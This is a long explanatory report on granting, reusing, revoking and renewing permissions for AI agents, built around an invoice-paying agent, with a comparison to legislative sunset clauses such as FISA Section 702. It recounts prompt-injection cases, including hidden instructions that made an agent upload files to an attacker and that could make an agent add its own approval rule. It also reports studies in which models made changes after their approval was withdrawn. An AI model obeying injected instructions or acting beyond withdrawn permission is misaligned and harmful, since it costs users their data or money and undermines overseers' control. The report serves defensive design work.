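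These results allow a rough estimate of what asking again would achieve. If reviewers caught 60% of harmful actions, as in Yan's group that decided every action, GPT-4.1's attack success after 64 tasks would be about 0.408 × 0.40 × 0.687, or 11%. If they caught 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, it would be about 24%, not much better than the 28% with stored approvals. These figures are only illustrations because the three studies used different kinds of actions, but they suggest that replacing stored approvals with repeated prompts is worthwhile only if somebody reads the prompts.

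### Fewer prompts through isolation

An agent can ask for permission less often if it runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that controls which files a program can change and which servers it can contact. Because the sandbox limits what can go wrong, the agent can run commands freely inside it and ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code.

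At that rate, a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16. The figure comes from the product's maker and measures the number of prompts, so it doesn't show whether people examine the remaining ones more carefully.

A stored approval for a destination allows everything the agent can do there, even if the agent runs in a sandbox. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's own servers, which it must do to work. A hidden instruction caused it to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers, and the sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic has since blocked requests that use credentials other than the user's.

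For the invoice agent, a sandbox could contain the part that reads attachments and extracts invoice details. The sandbox couldn't make payments safer, because a payment has to leave it to reach the bank.

### Reusable approvals with boundaries

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conleash, a system for agents using the Model Context Protocol that lets users choose how far an approval extends. If an agent asks to search for prices in a sales folder, for example, the user can allow searches of that folder but not of the whole computer.

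Conleash describes each call by where the data comes from (l), where it goes (m), whether it is sensitive (s) and what the call does to it (e), such as reading or deleting. A new call runs without a prompt only if it stays within an earlier approval on all four:

new call ⊑ approval ⇔ l ⊑ l′ and m ⊑ m′ and s ⊑ s′ and e ⊑ e′

The marked letters describe the approval, and ⊑ means "is no broader than". A search of another file in the sales folder passes. A search of the user's home folder fails on l, and deleting a file in the sales folder fails on e, so Conleash asks the user again in both cases. Users can also write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending certain files to outsiders, and these override any approval. In a study with 16 participants, Conleash correctly enforced 45 of 48 such prohibitions. The failures came from vague instructions such as "don't touch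 my photos".

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and counted 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as going beyond an earlier approval. An ordinary "always allow" caught none of them, while Conleash caught 278. The comparison favours Conleash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls had crossed one. It doesn't show how many of the 291 calls would have bothered the users, but it confirms that "always allow" gives them no second chance to object when an agent starts using an approved tool differently.

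The 16 participants tried both kinds of prompt. Before the study, 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With Conleash, which let them limit a lasting approval, they chose one in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. Earlier approvals then covered 41.9% of tool calls, which reduced interruptions without giving the agent the entire tool.

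Conleash has two weaknesses that matter for standing permissions. It uses a language model to classify each call, and although fixed software makes the final decision, the classification takes 4.69 seconds on average and is sometimes wrong. Its rules also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so a firm using a system like this would have to add an expiry date to each rule.

### Approvals tied to unchanged conditions

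Zhang and colleagues recommend storing the conditions an approval depended on and rechecking them before each reuse. If a condition has changed in a way that matters, the agent should ask again and show the person what changed.

For the script in the earlier example, the software could store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Editing the script would change the fingerprint, so the old approval would no longer apply. The prompt could then show the edited lines, which would be easier to judge than a command that looks the same as last time.

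It is hard to decide which conditions the fingerprint should include. A script's behavior may depend on other files, settings and the folder it runs in. If the fingerprint leaves one of these out, a dangerous change can go unnoticed, but if it covers everything, harmless updates will keep cancelling approvals and the prompts will return. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of conditions to future work.

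Anthropic points out that a user can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after the user approves it. Approval for a remote tool therefore needs to expire fairly soon, even if the tool's name and description stay the same.

Payments are easier because a few facts determine what a payment does. For example, an approval to treat Harrow Paper as a supplier can include the account number in the firm's records and lapse if that number changes.

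### Keeping prompts for acts that nobody can undo

If people lose concentration after dozens of prompts, it makes sense to save their attention for actions that could cause lasting harm. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to agents' requests. The paper recommends that prompts make clear whether an action can be reversed, and warns against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the person may be tired of answering. An agent that stopped asking after ten approvals in a row would be especially likely to do so when the person wasn't paying attention.

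Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar idea using an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project normally go ahead without review, because users can inspect and undo the edits. A language model checks riskier actions, such as most terminal commands and changes outside the project, for any that could destroy data or send it elsewhere. Auto mode keeps narrow stored approvals, such as permission to run a code formatter, but suspends broad ones that would let commands bypass the reviewer. The broad approvals apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

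In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A stored rule can likewise apply an old approval to an action with much larger consequences. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

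A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue, and contrasts the detail in a plan with the bare commands that most prompts display. A plan only helps if the software stops the agent from departing from it. For the invoice agent, the plan could list the supplier, account number and amount for each of the day's invoices. An employee could approve the list in one sitting, and the issuer would create a separate payment token for each invoice.

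### Which approvals the invoice agent may remember

The firm can let the agent reuse an approval only when repeating the action cannot move money, send information outside the firm or destroy a record. The stored approval must also name the exact action and resource, have an end date, and lapse if the relevant conditions change. Anything else needs a new decision each time.

| Approval | Remember it? | Terms |
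|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice folder | Yes | Reading only, for 30 days |
| Look up suppliers | Yes | Reading only, for 30 days or until the lookup tool changes |
| Accept Harrow Paper as a supplier | Yes | Only with the account number on record, until the next yearly check |
| Read another mail folder | For one run | Only the folder named in the request |
| Pay an invoice within the caps | No | One payment, within ten minutes |
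| Pay an invoice above $2,000 | No | An employee makes the payment |
| Add a supplier or change its account number | No | An employee confirms it using contact details already on file |

Accepting Harrow Paper as a supplier doesn't move any money, because every payment still needs an approved invoice. The remembered approval only saves an employee from checking the same account number every month.

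Forty payment decisions a month is fewer than two per working day, so the firm can make each one separately. The prompt should show the payee, account number, amount and invoice, and highlight anything that differs from the supplier's last bill. The gateway should store the approvals where the agent can't edit them. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could cause the agent to add an approval rule, and the next payment would go through without a prompt.

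## Withdrawing a permission while work is under way

Sometimes a grantor has to end a permission early. Suppose the invoice agent starts a run at 10:00. At 10:04 an employee notices it requesting access to mail folders it doesn't need, suspects a malicious email and withdraws all its permissions. By then the agent has started other tasks, and some of them can continue without it.

| What can continue | In the invoice run | What would stop it |
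|---|---|---|
| A derived token | A helper has exchanged the agent's mailbox token for one that lasts until 11:02 | Revoking the helper's token too |
| A cached decision | The mail service checked the agent's token at 10:03 and reuses the result for five minutes | Checking the token on every request |
| A queued job | A payment is waiting in the gateway's queue | Checking the permission again before sending the payment |
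| A scheduled run | The next run starts at 10:30 and requests new tokens | Cancelling the schedule and closing the grant at the issuer |
| A sub-agent | The helper keeps reading attachments after the main agent stops | Stopping the helper, or making its access depend on a heartbeat |
| An accepted operation | The bank accepted a payment at 10:03 | Nothing the firm controls, though it can ask the bank to recall the payment |

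### Stopping the program

The obvious first step is to stop the agent, but this may not stop everything it is doing. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that in all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the main program can stop waiting for but can't interrupt.

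Pausing for approval had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves a sensitive action, but in all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to prevent that action. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

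Models don't often create this situation. GPT-4o combined a sensitive action with another one in 14% of runs on tasks that Khan wrote to make this possible. On more natural tasks, models made their changes one at a time.

Common protocols don't guarantee that work will stop either. *Airlock* (2026) compares their controls and finds that under A2A, a standard for agents that give each other tasks, a service attempts cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation may ignore it.

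Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate refuses any action from a cancelled run. In the tests, it blocked every violation and added about a millisecond to each change. The invoice agent's payment gateway can serve as this gate.

### Revoking an OAuth token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard procedure for programs to revoke tokens they no longer need. The program sends the token and its own credentials to the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. A firm can't rely on a compromised agent to make this request, so an administrator needs a separate way to end the agent's access at the authorization server.

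RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a server revokes a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same consent, if it can. Otherwise, those access tokens work until they expire. Revoking only an access token may achieve very little, because the server can leave the refresh token active and the client can use it to get a new access token.

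The effect of a revocation also depends on how each service checks tokens. Some services check every request with the authorization server, so they detect a revocation the next time the agent calls. Others accept self-contained tokens, which they can check without contacting the server. RFC 7009 doesn't define how a revocation reaches those services. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes revoking such tokens as extremely hard or even impossible, and notes that adding an online check slows every transaction.

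A success response is weak evidence that the agent has lost access. The server sends the same response whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one, so a mistyped token can look like a successful revocation. The change may also reach some of the provider's servers later than others. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the program must treat the token as still existing. The firm should therefore check the mail service's logs for requests that succeeded after 10:04.

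### Why revocation needs an end date behind it

Unlike expiry, revocation works only when a message reaches every service that accepts the token. With both in place, the token survives a withdrawal for whichever time is shorter:

survival time = min(delay before the revocation arrives, time left before expiry)

Someone withdraws permission at 10:04 for a payment token that expires at 10:10. The token remains usable for 30 seconds if the message telling the bank takes that long to arrive, or for the full six minutes if it never arrives.

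If a revocation message is lost, the permission stays on. A permission that must be renewed turns off when a renewal message is lost, which can interrupt legitimate work but is safer when someone suspects an attack.

Expiry doesn't cover everything in the first table. The helper's mailbox token has its own, later end date, and a payment the bank has already accepted no longer depends on a token.

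### Tracing permissions that depended on the grant

To withdraw the helper's access correctly, the firm has to know where that access came from. If the helper can read invoices only because the invoice agent passed on a permission, it should lose access when the invoice agent does. If the accounts department also gave the helper permission directly, it should keep its access. A list of who can currently read invoices doesn't show which case applies.

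*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a system must store to track which agents have access. With ten agents, one permission and no revocation, it needs ten yes-or-no facts, one for whether each agent has access. With revocation, it may need about 100, because each agent could have received the permission from the owner or from any of the nine other agents. The amount of information grows with the number of agents if permissions can't be revoked, and with the square of that number if they can.

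Language models are poor at reconstructing these facts from a summary. In one test, four models judged 16 pairs of cases that had identical current permissions but needed opposite decisions after a revocation. Using short extracts from the event history, each model got both cases right in at most two pairs. When a trusted service also supplied the correct decision, each got 15 or 16 pairs right. An agent should therefore ask the authorization service whether it still has permission, and the service should keep the full record of grants.

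### Temporary handles

Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* describes PORTICO, a system that gives coding agents temporary handles, which are references an agent must present to use a resource. Because the handles are temporary, there are fewer permissions to withdraw. Before a task, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the extra ones it may request, and the events that end them.

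In the main example, a coding agent adds a timeout setting to one file and finds that it must also change a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates handles tied to that task, file and type of access.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the options the model sees.
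5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses the request before anything happens.

The model may still have the file's name, but the name alone gives it no access. Only events from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or an action by an authenticated person, can end or reopen a permission. A message from the model that it has finished doesn't count.

Besides the ten reuse attempts described earlier, Santos-Grueiro tested six scripted attempts to write to a file with an old handle. PORTICO blocked all six, while a version that never withdrew permissions carried out all six. The result was the same in six cases where a live model was told to reuse its handle for a file change, a version-control change or a network request.

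Agents completed fewer runs with these protections. On tasks that often needed extra access, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. On real code projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap on code projects to contracts that ended permissions too early or had no trusted way to reopen them, and to models that didn't request permission again.

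PORTICO also handled one request at a time in these tests. If a request has passed the check but is still running when the permission ends, the system needs to check again immediately before the action takes effect.

### Checking permission at the moment of effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines that last check. The paper begins with 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, a user approved a plugin at a fixed version, but Claude Code used the latest version from a branch with the same name. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. In one case, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the approval, and in another it carried out a queued action after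 the owner had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common these flaws are across agent products.

Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires the service making a lasting change to find at least one complete justification for it at that moment. For an invoice payment, this means that:

- the approval is still in force
- the invoice hasn't changed since the approval
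- any required checks are complete
- the payee and amount match the approval
- nobody has cancelled the run.

All five facts must belong to the same approval. Suppose an employee approves a $1,240 invoice, and the supplier then sends a corrected version with the same total but fewer goods. A manager approves the corrected version and later withdraws that approval. A system that combines the employee's approval, which is still in force, with the manager's record of the current version could pay the corrected invoice even though nobody currently approves it.

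The rule is harder to apply when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation for the exact action, which the approval service issues and the second service uses up as it makes the change. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation that already exists, so the action can still happen until the reservation expires:

latest use after issue = lifetime + 2 × maximum clock error

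A ten-second reservation could therefore work for up to 12 seconds if the clocks are accurate to within one second. The invoice agent's payment token has the same weakness for ten minutes. The issuer can reduce the risk by creating the token just before payment and setting it to expire within seconds.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice a withdrawal on their own. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service didn't check permission.

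| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are lower because they leave out runs in which its provider refused a request. GPT was the only model that usually consulted the status tool after the change. Notices worked better, but they have to arrive before the model acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, it sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

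In a separate coding experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 attempts succeeded when the service checked only the state of the code, and none did when it also checked the approval. In 11 of the 12 runs where the service refused, the agents instead published to a test system for which they had separate approval.

Evaluations that measure only task success can miss changes that a model makes after losing permission. Santos-Grueiro added withdrawals of permission to three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and the benchmark's official scorer gave full marks for such changes.

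### Establishing that all the work has stopped

The firm can't tell from a check at the bank whether work is still waiting elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a remote worker that handles jobs for two owners, A and B. A's task puts a job in a queue, and A then withdraws permission. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and detects that the local program has exited. But the job is still in the queue, and the worker can carry it out. Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also stop B's legitimate work.

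Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new protected action. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original grant. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Close the root grant.** A permanent record of the withdrawal prevents anyone from issuing or widening permissions under it. The system also fixes a list of the services involved and the messages already in transit.
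2. **Fence each provider.** Each service starts refusing new operations under the old grant. Operations that it accepted before this fence still stand, but it must produce a receipt for each one.
3. **Account for work in transit.** Every message on the list must end up accepted, refused or expired. Without this step, two services could both report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.
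4. **Keep independent work.** B's jobs can continue. A job that relied on A's grant can continue only if it has separate permission and explicitly switches to it.
5. **Report the result.** The result is "stopped" if all the evidence is complete, "not stopped" if the system finds live work, and "unknown" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns "unknown" into "stopped".

The third step is a simple count:

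messages in transit at closing = accepted + refused + expired

Suppose the gateway has sent three payment orders to the bank. The bank accepted one before its fence and refused another. If complete records show that the third order is still pending, the result is "not stopped". If the bank can't establish what happened to that order, the result is "unknown".

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 scripted cases. The late action went ahead in two cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in one where the system closed the grant but installed no fence. When the system closed the grant and installed a fence, it refused the same action in two cases. It also refused late actions in a case after a restart and in another involving a process that had started with outdated records. All 17 cases produced the expected result, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that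 the researchers had altered. The tests ran locally with simulated services, so they support the protocol's logic but don't show that real providers can follow it.

The protocol is demanding for providers, each of which must list all work that depends on a grant, refuse new operations from a definite moment and produce reliable receipts. The grantor must also know every route the agent can use to reach a protected service. If a provider offers no status query, fence, reliable expiry or receipt, the result has to be "unknown". Zhu and Wang argue that no outside observer could do better, because a service with a hidden job can look identical to one without.

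Even a result of "stopped" doesn't undo completed actions. If the bank accepted a fraudulent payment at 10:03, the protocol would record it, but the firm would still have to recover the money.

### A withdrawal procedure for the invoice agent

The firm can follow a simpler version of this procedure:

1. Close the grant at the token issuer and cancel scheduled runs. If the issuer stays open, the agent can replace each token as the firm revokes it.
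2. Block the agent at the payment gateway, including any payments in the queue.
3. Revoke the agent's refresh and access tokens, then use the grant records to find and revoke the helper's tokens.
4. Stop the agent and its helper.
5. Ask the bank for the status of every payment from the run, using the payment references, and request a recall where necessary.
6. Wait for any token that the firm couldn't revoke to expire, then check each service's logs.
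7. Record each service as stopped, not stopped or unknown.

The firm blocks access at the gateway before stopping the program because the block works even if the stop command fails. The block also protects the account until other services receive notice of the revocation.

Several signs would show that the withdrawal has failed:

- The issuer creates another token under the closed grant.
- A service accepts a request from the agent or its helper after confirming the revocation.
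- A new run starts.
- The number of queued payments doesn't match the number sent, refused and cancelled.
- The bank reports a payment that has no acceptance record from before the block.

If the bank doesn't answer, the payment's status stays unknown and an employee should phone the bank. Nobody should resend the payment in the meantime, because the bank may already have made it.

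## Renewing a permission or letting it lapse

The invoice agent's permission to read the invoice folder ends after 30 days, so every month the firm has to decide whether to grant it again. Computer scientists use the term "lease" for a grant that ends unless somebody renews it. Legislatures have long used a similar device, the sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. An English bankruptcy law of 1705 had one, and so did a tax law that the first US Congress passed.

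### What an end date changes

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that a temporary law ends if nobody acts, while a permanent one continues. Because passing any law takes a lot of effort, this difference can decide whether a law stays in force.

An end date matters most when a president wants to keep a power. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains that Congress can take away a permanent power only by passing a new law. The president will probably veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the power has an end date, a majority in one chamber can end it by refusing to renew it. On June 11, 2026, the House voted 198–218 against extending a major surveillance power, which lapsed the next day. Overriding a veto to repeal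 a permanent power would have taken 278 of those 416 votes and two-thirds of the Senate.

Lauenroth contrasts this with the 2001 law that authorised military force after the September 11 attacks, which has no end date. Congress did not revise or replace it, and the Obama administration later relied on it to fight Islamic State. In the terms used for agents, the law left residual authority that nobody had to justify again.

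An end date also forces a review. Gersen traces this argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress can fund an army for only two years at a time. Hamilton expected each vote to make lawmakers reconsider the army and to give opponents a chance to alert the public. Gersen adds that lawmakers know more at the second vote than at the first. A temporary law is especially useful after a frightening event, when people tend to overestimate the risk, because it lets Congress act at once without committing itself for good. Venture capitalists similarly fund a new company in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. The firm knows much more about the invoice agent after 30 days of logs than it did on the first day.

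Finally, an end date gives critics leverage, since supporters need their votes to renew the power. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the same effect in US states, where the legislature can influence what an agency does by threatening to let it expire.

These benefits have a cost, because somebody has to do the work again at each renewal. Leaving aside the effort of defending a law between votes, Gersen's analysis implies that a temporary law takes less effort than a permanent one when:

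first cost + δᵏ × renewal cost < cost of a permanent law

Here k is the number of years until renewal, and δ is a number below 1 that gives future work less weight. Suppose the firm would spend four hours checking a permanent grant but only one hour checking a 30-day grant, because a mistake would last a month at most. If each renewal takes 15 minutes and future work counts in full, the temporary grant will have taken as much work as the permanent one after 12 renewals, or about a year. With shorter terms, the totals become equal sooner.

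### Routine renewals and broader grants

A review is useful only if the reviewers are willing to change something. Gersen describes a US tax credit for hiring certain workers that Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen finds no general pattern of automatic renewal or termination, and notes that the quality of the review varies even between renewals of the same law.

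Others are more pessimistic. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The UK Parliament has had to vote on renewing some counterterrorism powers, and the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that most of the renewal debates were poorly attended. A guide from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2022) says that sunset clauses often fail to stop emergency measures from continuing.

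Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that an end date meant to limit a harsh counterterrorism law can instead help it pass and stay in force. Legislators who are worried about the law may accept it because it is temporary, but later reviews may not correct it. Lauenroth replies that this confuses correlation with causation, since lawmakers tend to add end dates to laws that are controversial anyway.

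In *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Underhill and Ayres tested part of Berman's argument with an experiment on 1,639 US adults. Each participant read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They randomly varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and whether it had no end date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. End dates didn't increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants were members of the public, so legislators may behave differently.

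A study of Israel's parliament, *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general. It also found cases where the government used sunset clauses to overcome objections and avoid scrutiny. The higher pass rate doesn't prove the clauses helped, because a government may add them to the bills it most wants to pass.

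A manager setting up an agent could make the same mistake. One who would refuse to give it permanent access to a whole mailbox might agree to 30 days, then renew the access every month because nothing has gone wrong. The firm should therefore choose the scope as if the permission were permanent.

Renewal also depends on what happens without it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the votes and concludes that renewal depends on whether key lawmakers can accept the permanent law that would apply after the temporary one ends. Similarly, the firm will renew almost any permission if suppliers go unpaid whenever the agent loses access, but it can refuse if an employee can easily pay the invoices by hand.

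### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. There are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search them for a particular American's messages without a warrant. Critics in both parties have tried for almost two decades to require a warrant for these searches.

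Congress has set an end date each time it has renewed the power.

| Date | Decision | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Congress creates the power | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Five-year renewal | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Six-year renewal, after a short extension | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Short extension in the annual defence bill | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Two-year renewal | April 20, 2026 |
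| April 2026 | Ten-day extension | April 30, 2026 |
| April 2026 | 45-day extension | June 12, 2026 |
| June 2026 | House rejects another extension | None: the power lapses |

The renewals gave critics repeated chances to change the law, and they came close. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). In April 2026 House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal with limited reforms, but more than a dozen Republicans blocked it. About 20 Republicans then joined most Democrats to defeat an 18-month renewal without changes, and the House settled for a ten-day renewal.

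Before that extension ran out, the House passed a bill with more concessions. KIOS reports that the bill would have required lawyers to approve targeted searches for Americans' information, officials to justify each search in writing, and courts to punish deliberate misuse with up to five years in prison. It still didn't require a warrant. The bill failed in the Senate because House Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension, which the House passed by 261 to 111.

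The final lapse also involved a dispute over an appointment. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN that the parties had been about to agree on an extension. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that Democrats could no longer support the extension after that. Republicans said the appointment shouldn't affect the vote. It is debatable whether this counts as losing a power by accident, because the danger of a power depends partly on who controls it.

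Shutt, in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, describes the lapse as the first missed deadline in nearly two decades, though according to Lauenroth the April 2024 renewal also came a few hours late. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the programme, explains that the end date applied to the whole part of FISA that contains Section 702, including powers to target Americans abroad. The older parts of FISA have no end date, so agencies could still ask a court for an order against an individual target.

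Lawmakers have also had to debate the power without all the evidence. In September, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the administration was almost two weeks late in releasing a surveillance court opinion that might strengthen the case for reform. A review is weaker when the people who want the power renewed control the information about how they have used it.

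After the November elections, supporters wanted to renew Section 702 before a new Democratic majority took over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan to attach it to the defence bill. Himes, who supports the programme, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". His warning suggests the lapse had strengthened the critics' position, although the election result had also strengthened it.

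The power remained lapsed in early December. Spiering's *White House Pushes Congressional Republicans to Exit with a Bang* reports that the White House was pressing Congress to renew it before the end of the year. But Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) says some key lawmakers feared that the defence bill itself would fail for the first time in decades.

### When a power ends but its grants continue

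The lapse did not stop the surveillance. A special court approves Section 702 collection once a year, and the law lets collection continue until the current approval expires. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives that date as March 17, 2027, 278 days after the lapse.

Some people doubted that this would work. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported in April that some phone companies might stop cooperating if the law lapsed, for fear of legal liability. Senator Chuck Grassley warned of lawsuits and a possible temporary halt. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants the law reformed, told NPR that companies still had to comply and that the court would have 30 days to settle any challenge. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), which carries the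 interview, reports that companies risked fines of $250,000 a day for refusing. In November, Sledge reported that the agencies could still collect communications under the existing orders.

The date on which a power really ends is therefore:

real end = max(end of the power, end of the last grant made under it)

For Section 702, that date is March 17, 2027. If the court had renewed its yearly approval the day before the lapse, collection could have continued for almost another year. The arrangement protected the agencies from a sudden loss, but it also let lawmakers miss the June deadline without facing the consequences.

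Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records with a court order, also went through last-minute renewals. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* describes an extension that Congress attached to a defence spending law in December 2009, followed by a one-year renewal that President Obama signed the day before the new deadline. Congress let Section 215 lapse in March 2020. However, the law contained a savings clause, which keeps some permissions in force after a power ends. The FBI could still use Section 215 in investigations that had started before the lapse, and for offences that had occurred before it.

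That clause had no final date. A foreign intelligence investigation can stay open for years, and the FBI could seek new orders throughout. Under Section 702, by contrast, the existing approval had a known end date at the time of the lapse.

Letting some work continue after a permission expires can be sensible, because stopping everything at once can leave tasks half finished. Gersen quotes a much narrower savings clause in the US Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which was due to last about five years. Officials already commissioned to handle a bankruptcy could complete it after the act expired, but nobody could open new cases.

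| Law | What could continue | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Collection under the current court approval | March 17, 2027 |
| Section 215 | Use in investigations that began before the lapse, or for earlier offences | No fixed date |
| Bankruptcy Act of 1800 | Bankruptcies already under way | The completion of each one |

An end date on a permission works only if any access granted under it also ends by that date. Suppose the firm allows its token issuer to issue tokens to the invoice agent until June 30. If the issuer creates a 30-day mailbox token on June 30, the agent can read invoices until July 30. The firm can prevent this by applying the expiry rule it already uses for tokens passed to helpers, so that the mailbox token also expires on June 30.

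The only exception the firm can make is to let the agent's separate permission to check a payment's status last seven days longer. Nobody can extend that period.

### Consumers and open banking

Open banking rules let people connect an app, such as a budgeting tool, to their bank account. This gives the app standing permission to read their financial data, and regulators have tried several approaches to renewing it.

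European rules originally made customers log in to their bank again at least every 90 days to keep an app connected to their account. App companies complained that they lost customers at this step, and the European Commission lengthened the period to 180 days from July 2023. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority kept the 90-day period but changed its rules in 2022 so that customers confirm in the app that they still want the connection, usually without another bank login. If they don't confirm, the app has to stop collecting data. In Australia, a consumer's consent lasts at most 12 months.

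Even a modest loss at each renewal adds up. If 10% of customers dropped out every time, an app would keep the following shares of its customers after a year:

| Renewal period | Renewals in a year | Customers who remain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 0.9⁴ = 66% |
| 180 days | 2 | 0.9² = 81% |
| 12 months | 1 | 90% |

The 10% figure is only an illustration. Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because it would include two groups. Some customers have stopped using the app, and for them the lapse removes a permission they no longer need. Others still want to use the app but miss the message or give up on the login. An app company could estimate the size of the second group by counting how many customers reconnect within a few weeks.

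The UK's method reduces the second kind of loss while still requiring a decision. The firm can do the same by letting the invoice agent's owner renew a permission in one step and having software replace the credentials. If someone had to set up the mailbox connection again by hand at each renewal, the firm would have a reason to choose longer permission periods.

### Access reviews in companies

Many companies hold periodic access reviews, in which managers go through a list of who can use which systems and confirm or remove each permission. Little public evidence shows how many unneeded permissions these reviews remove, or how often managers simply approve the whole list.

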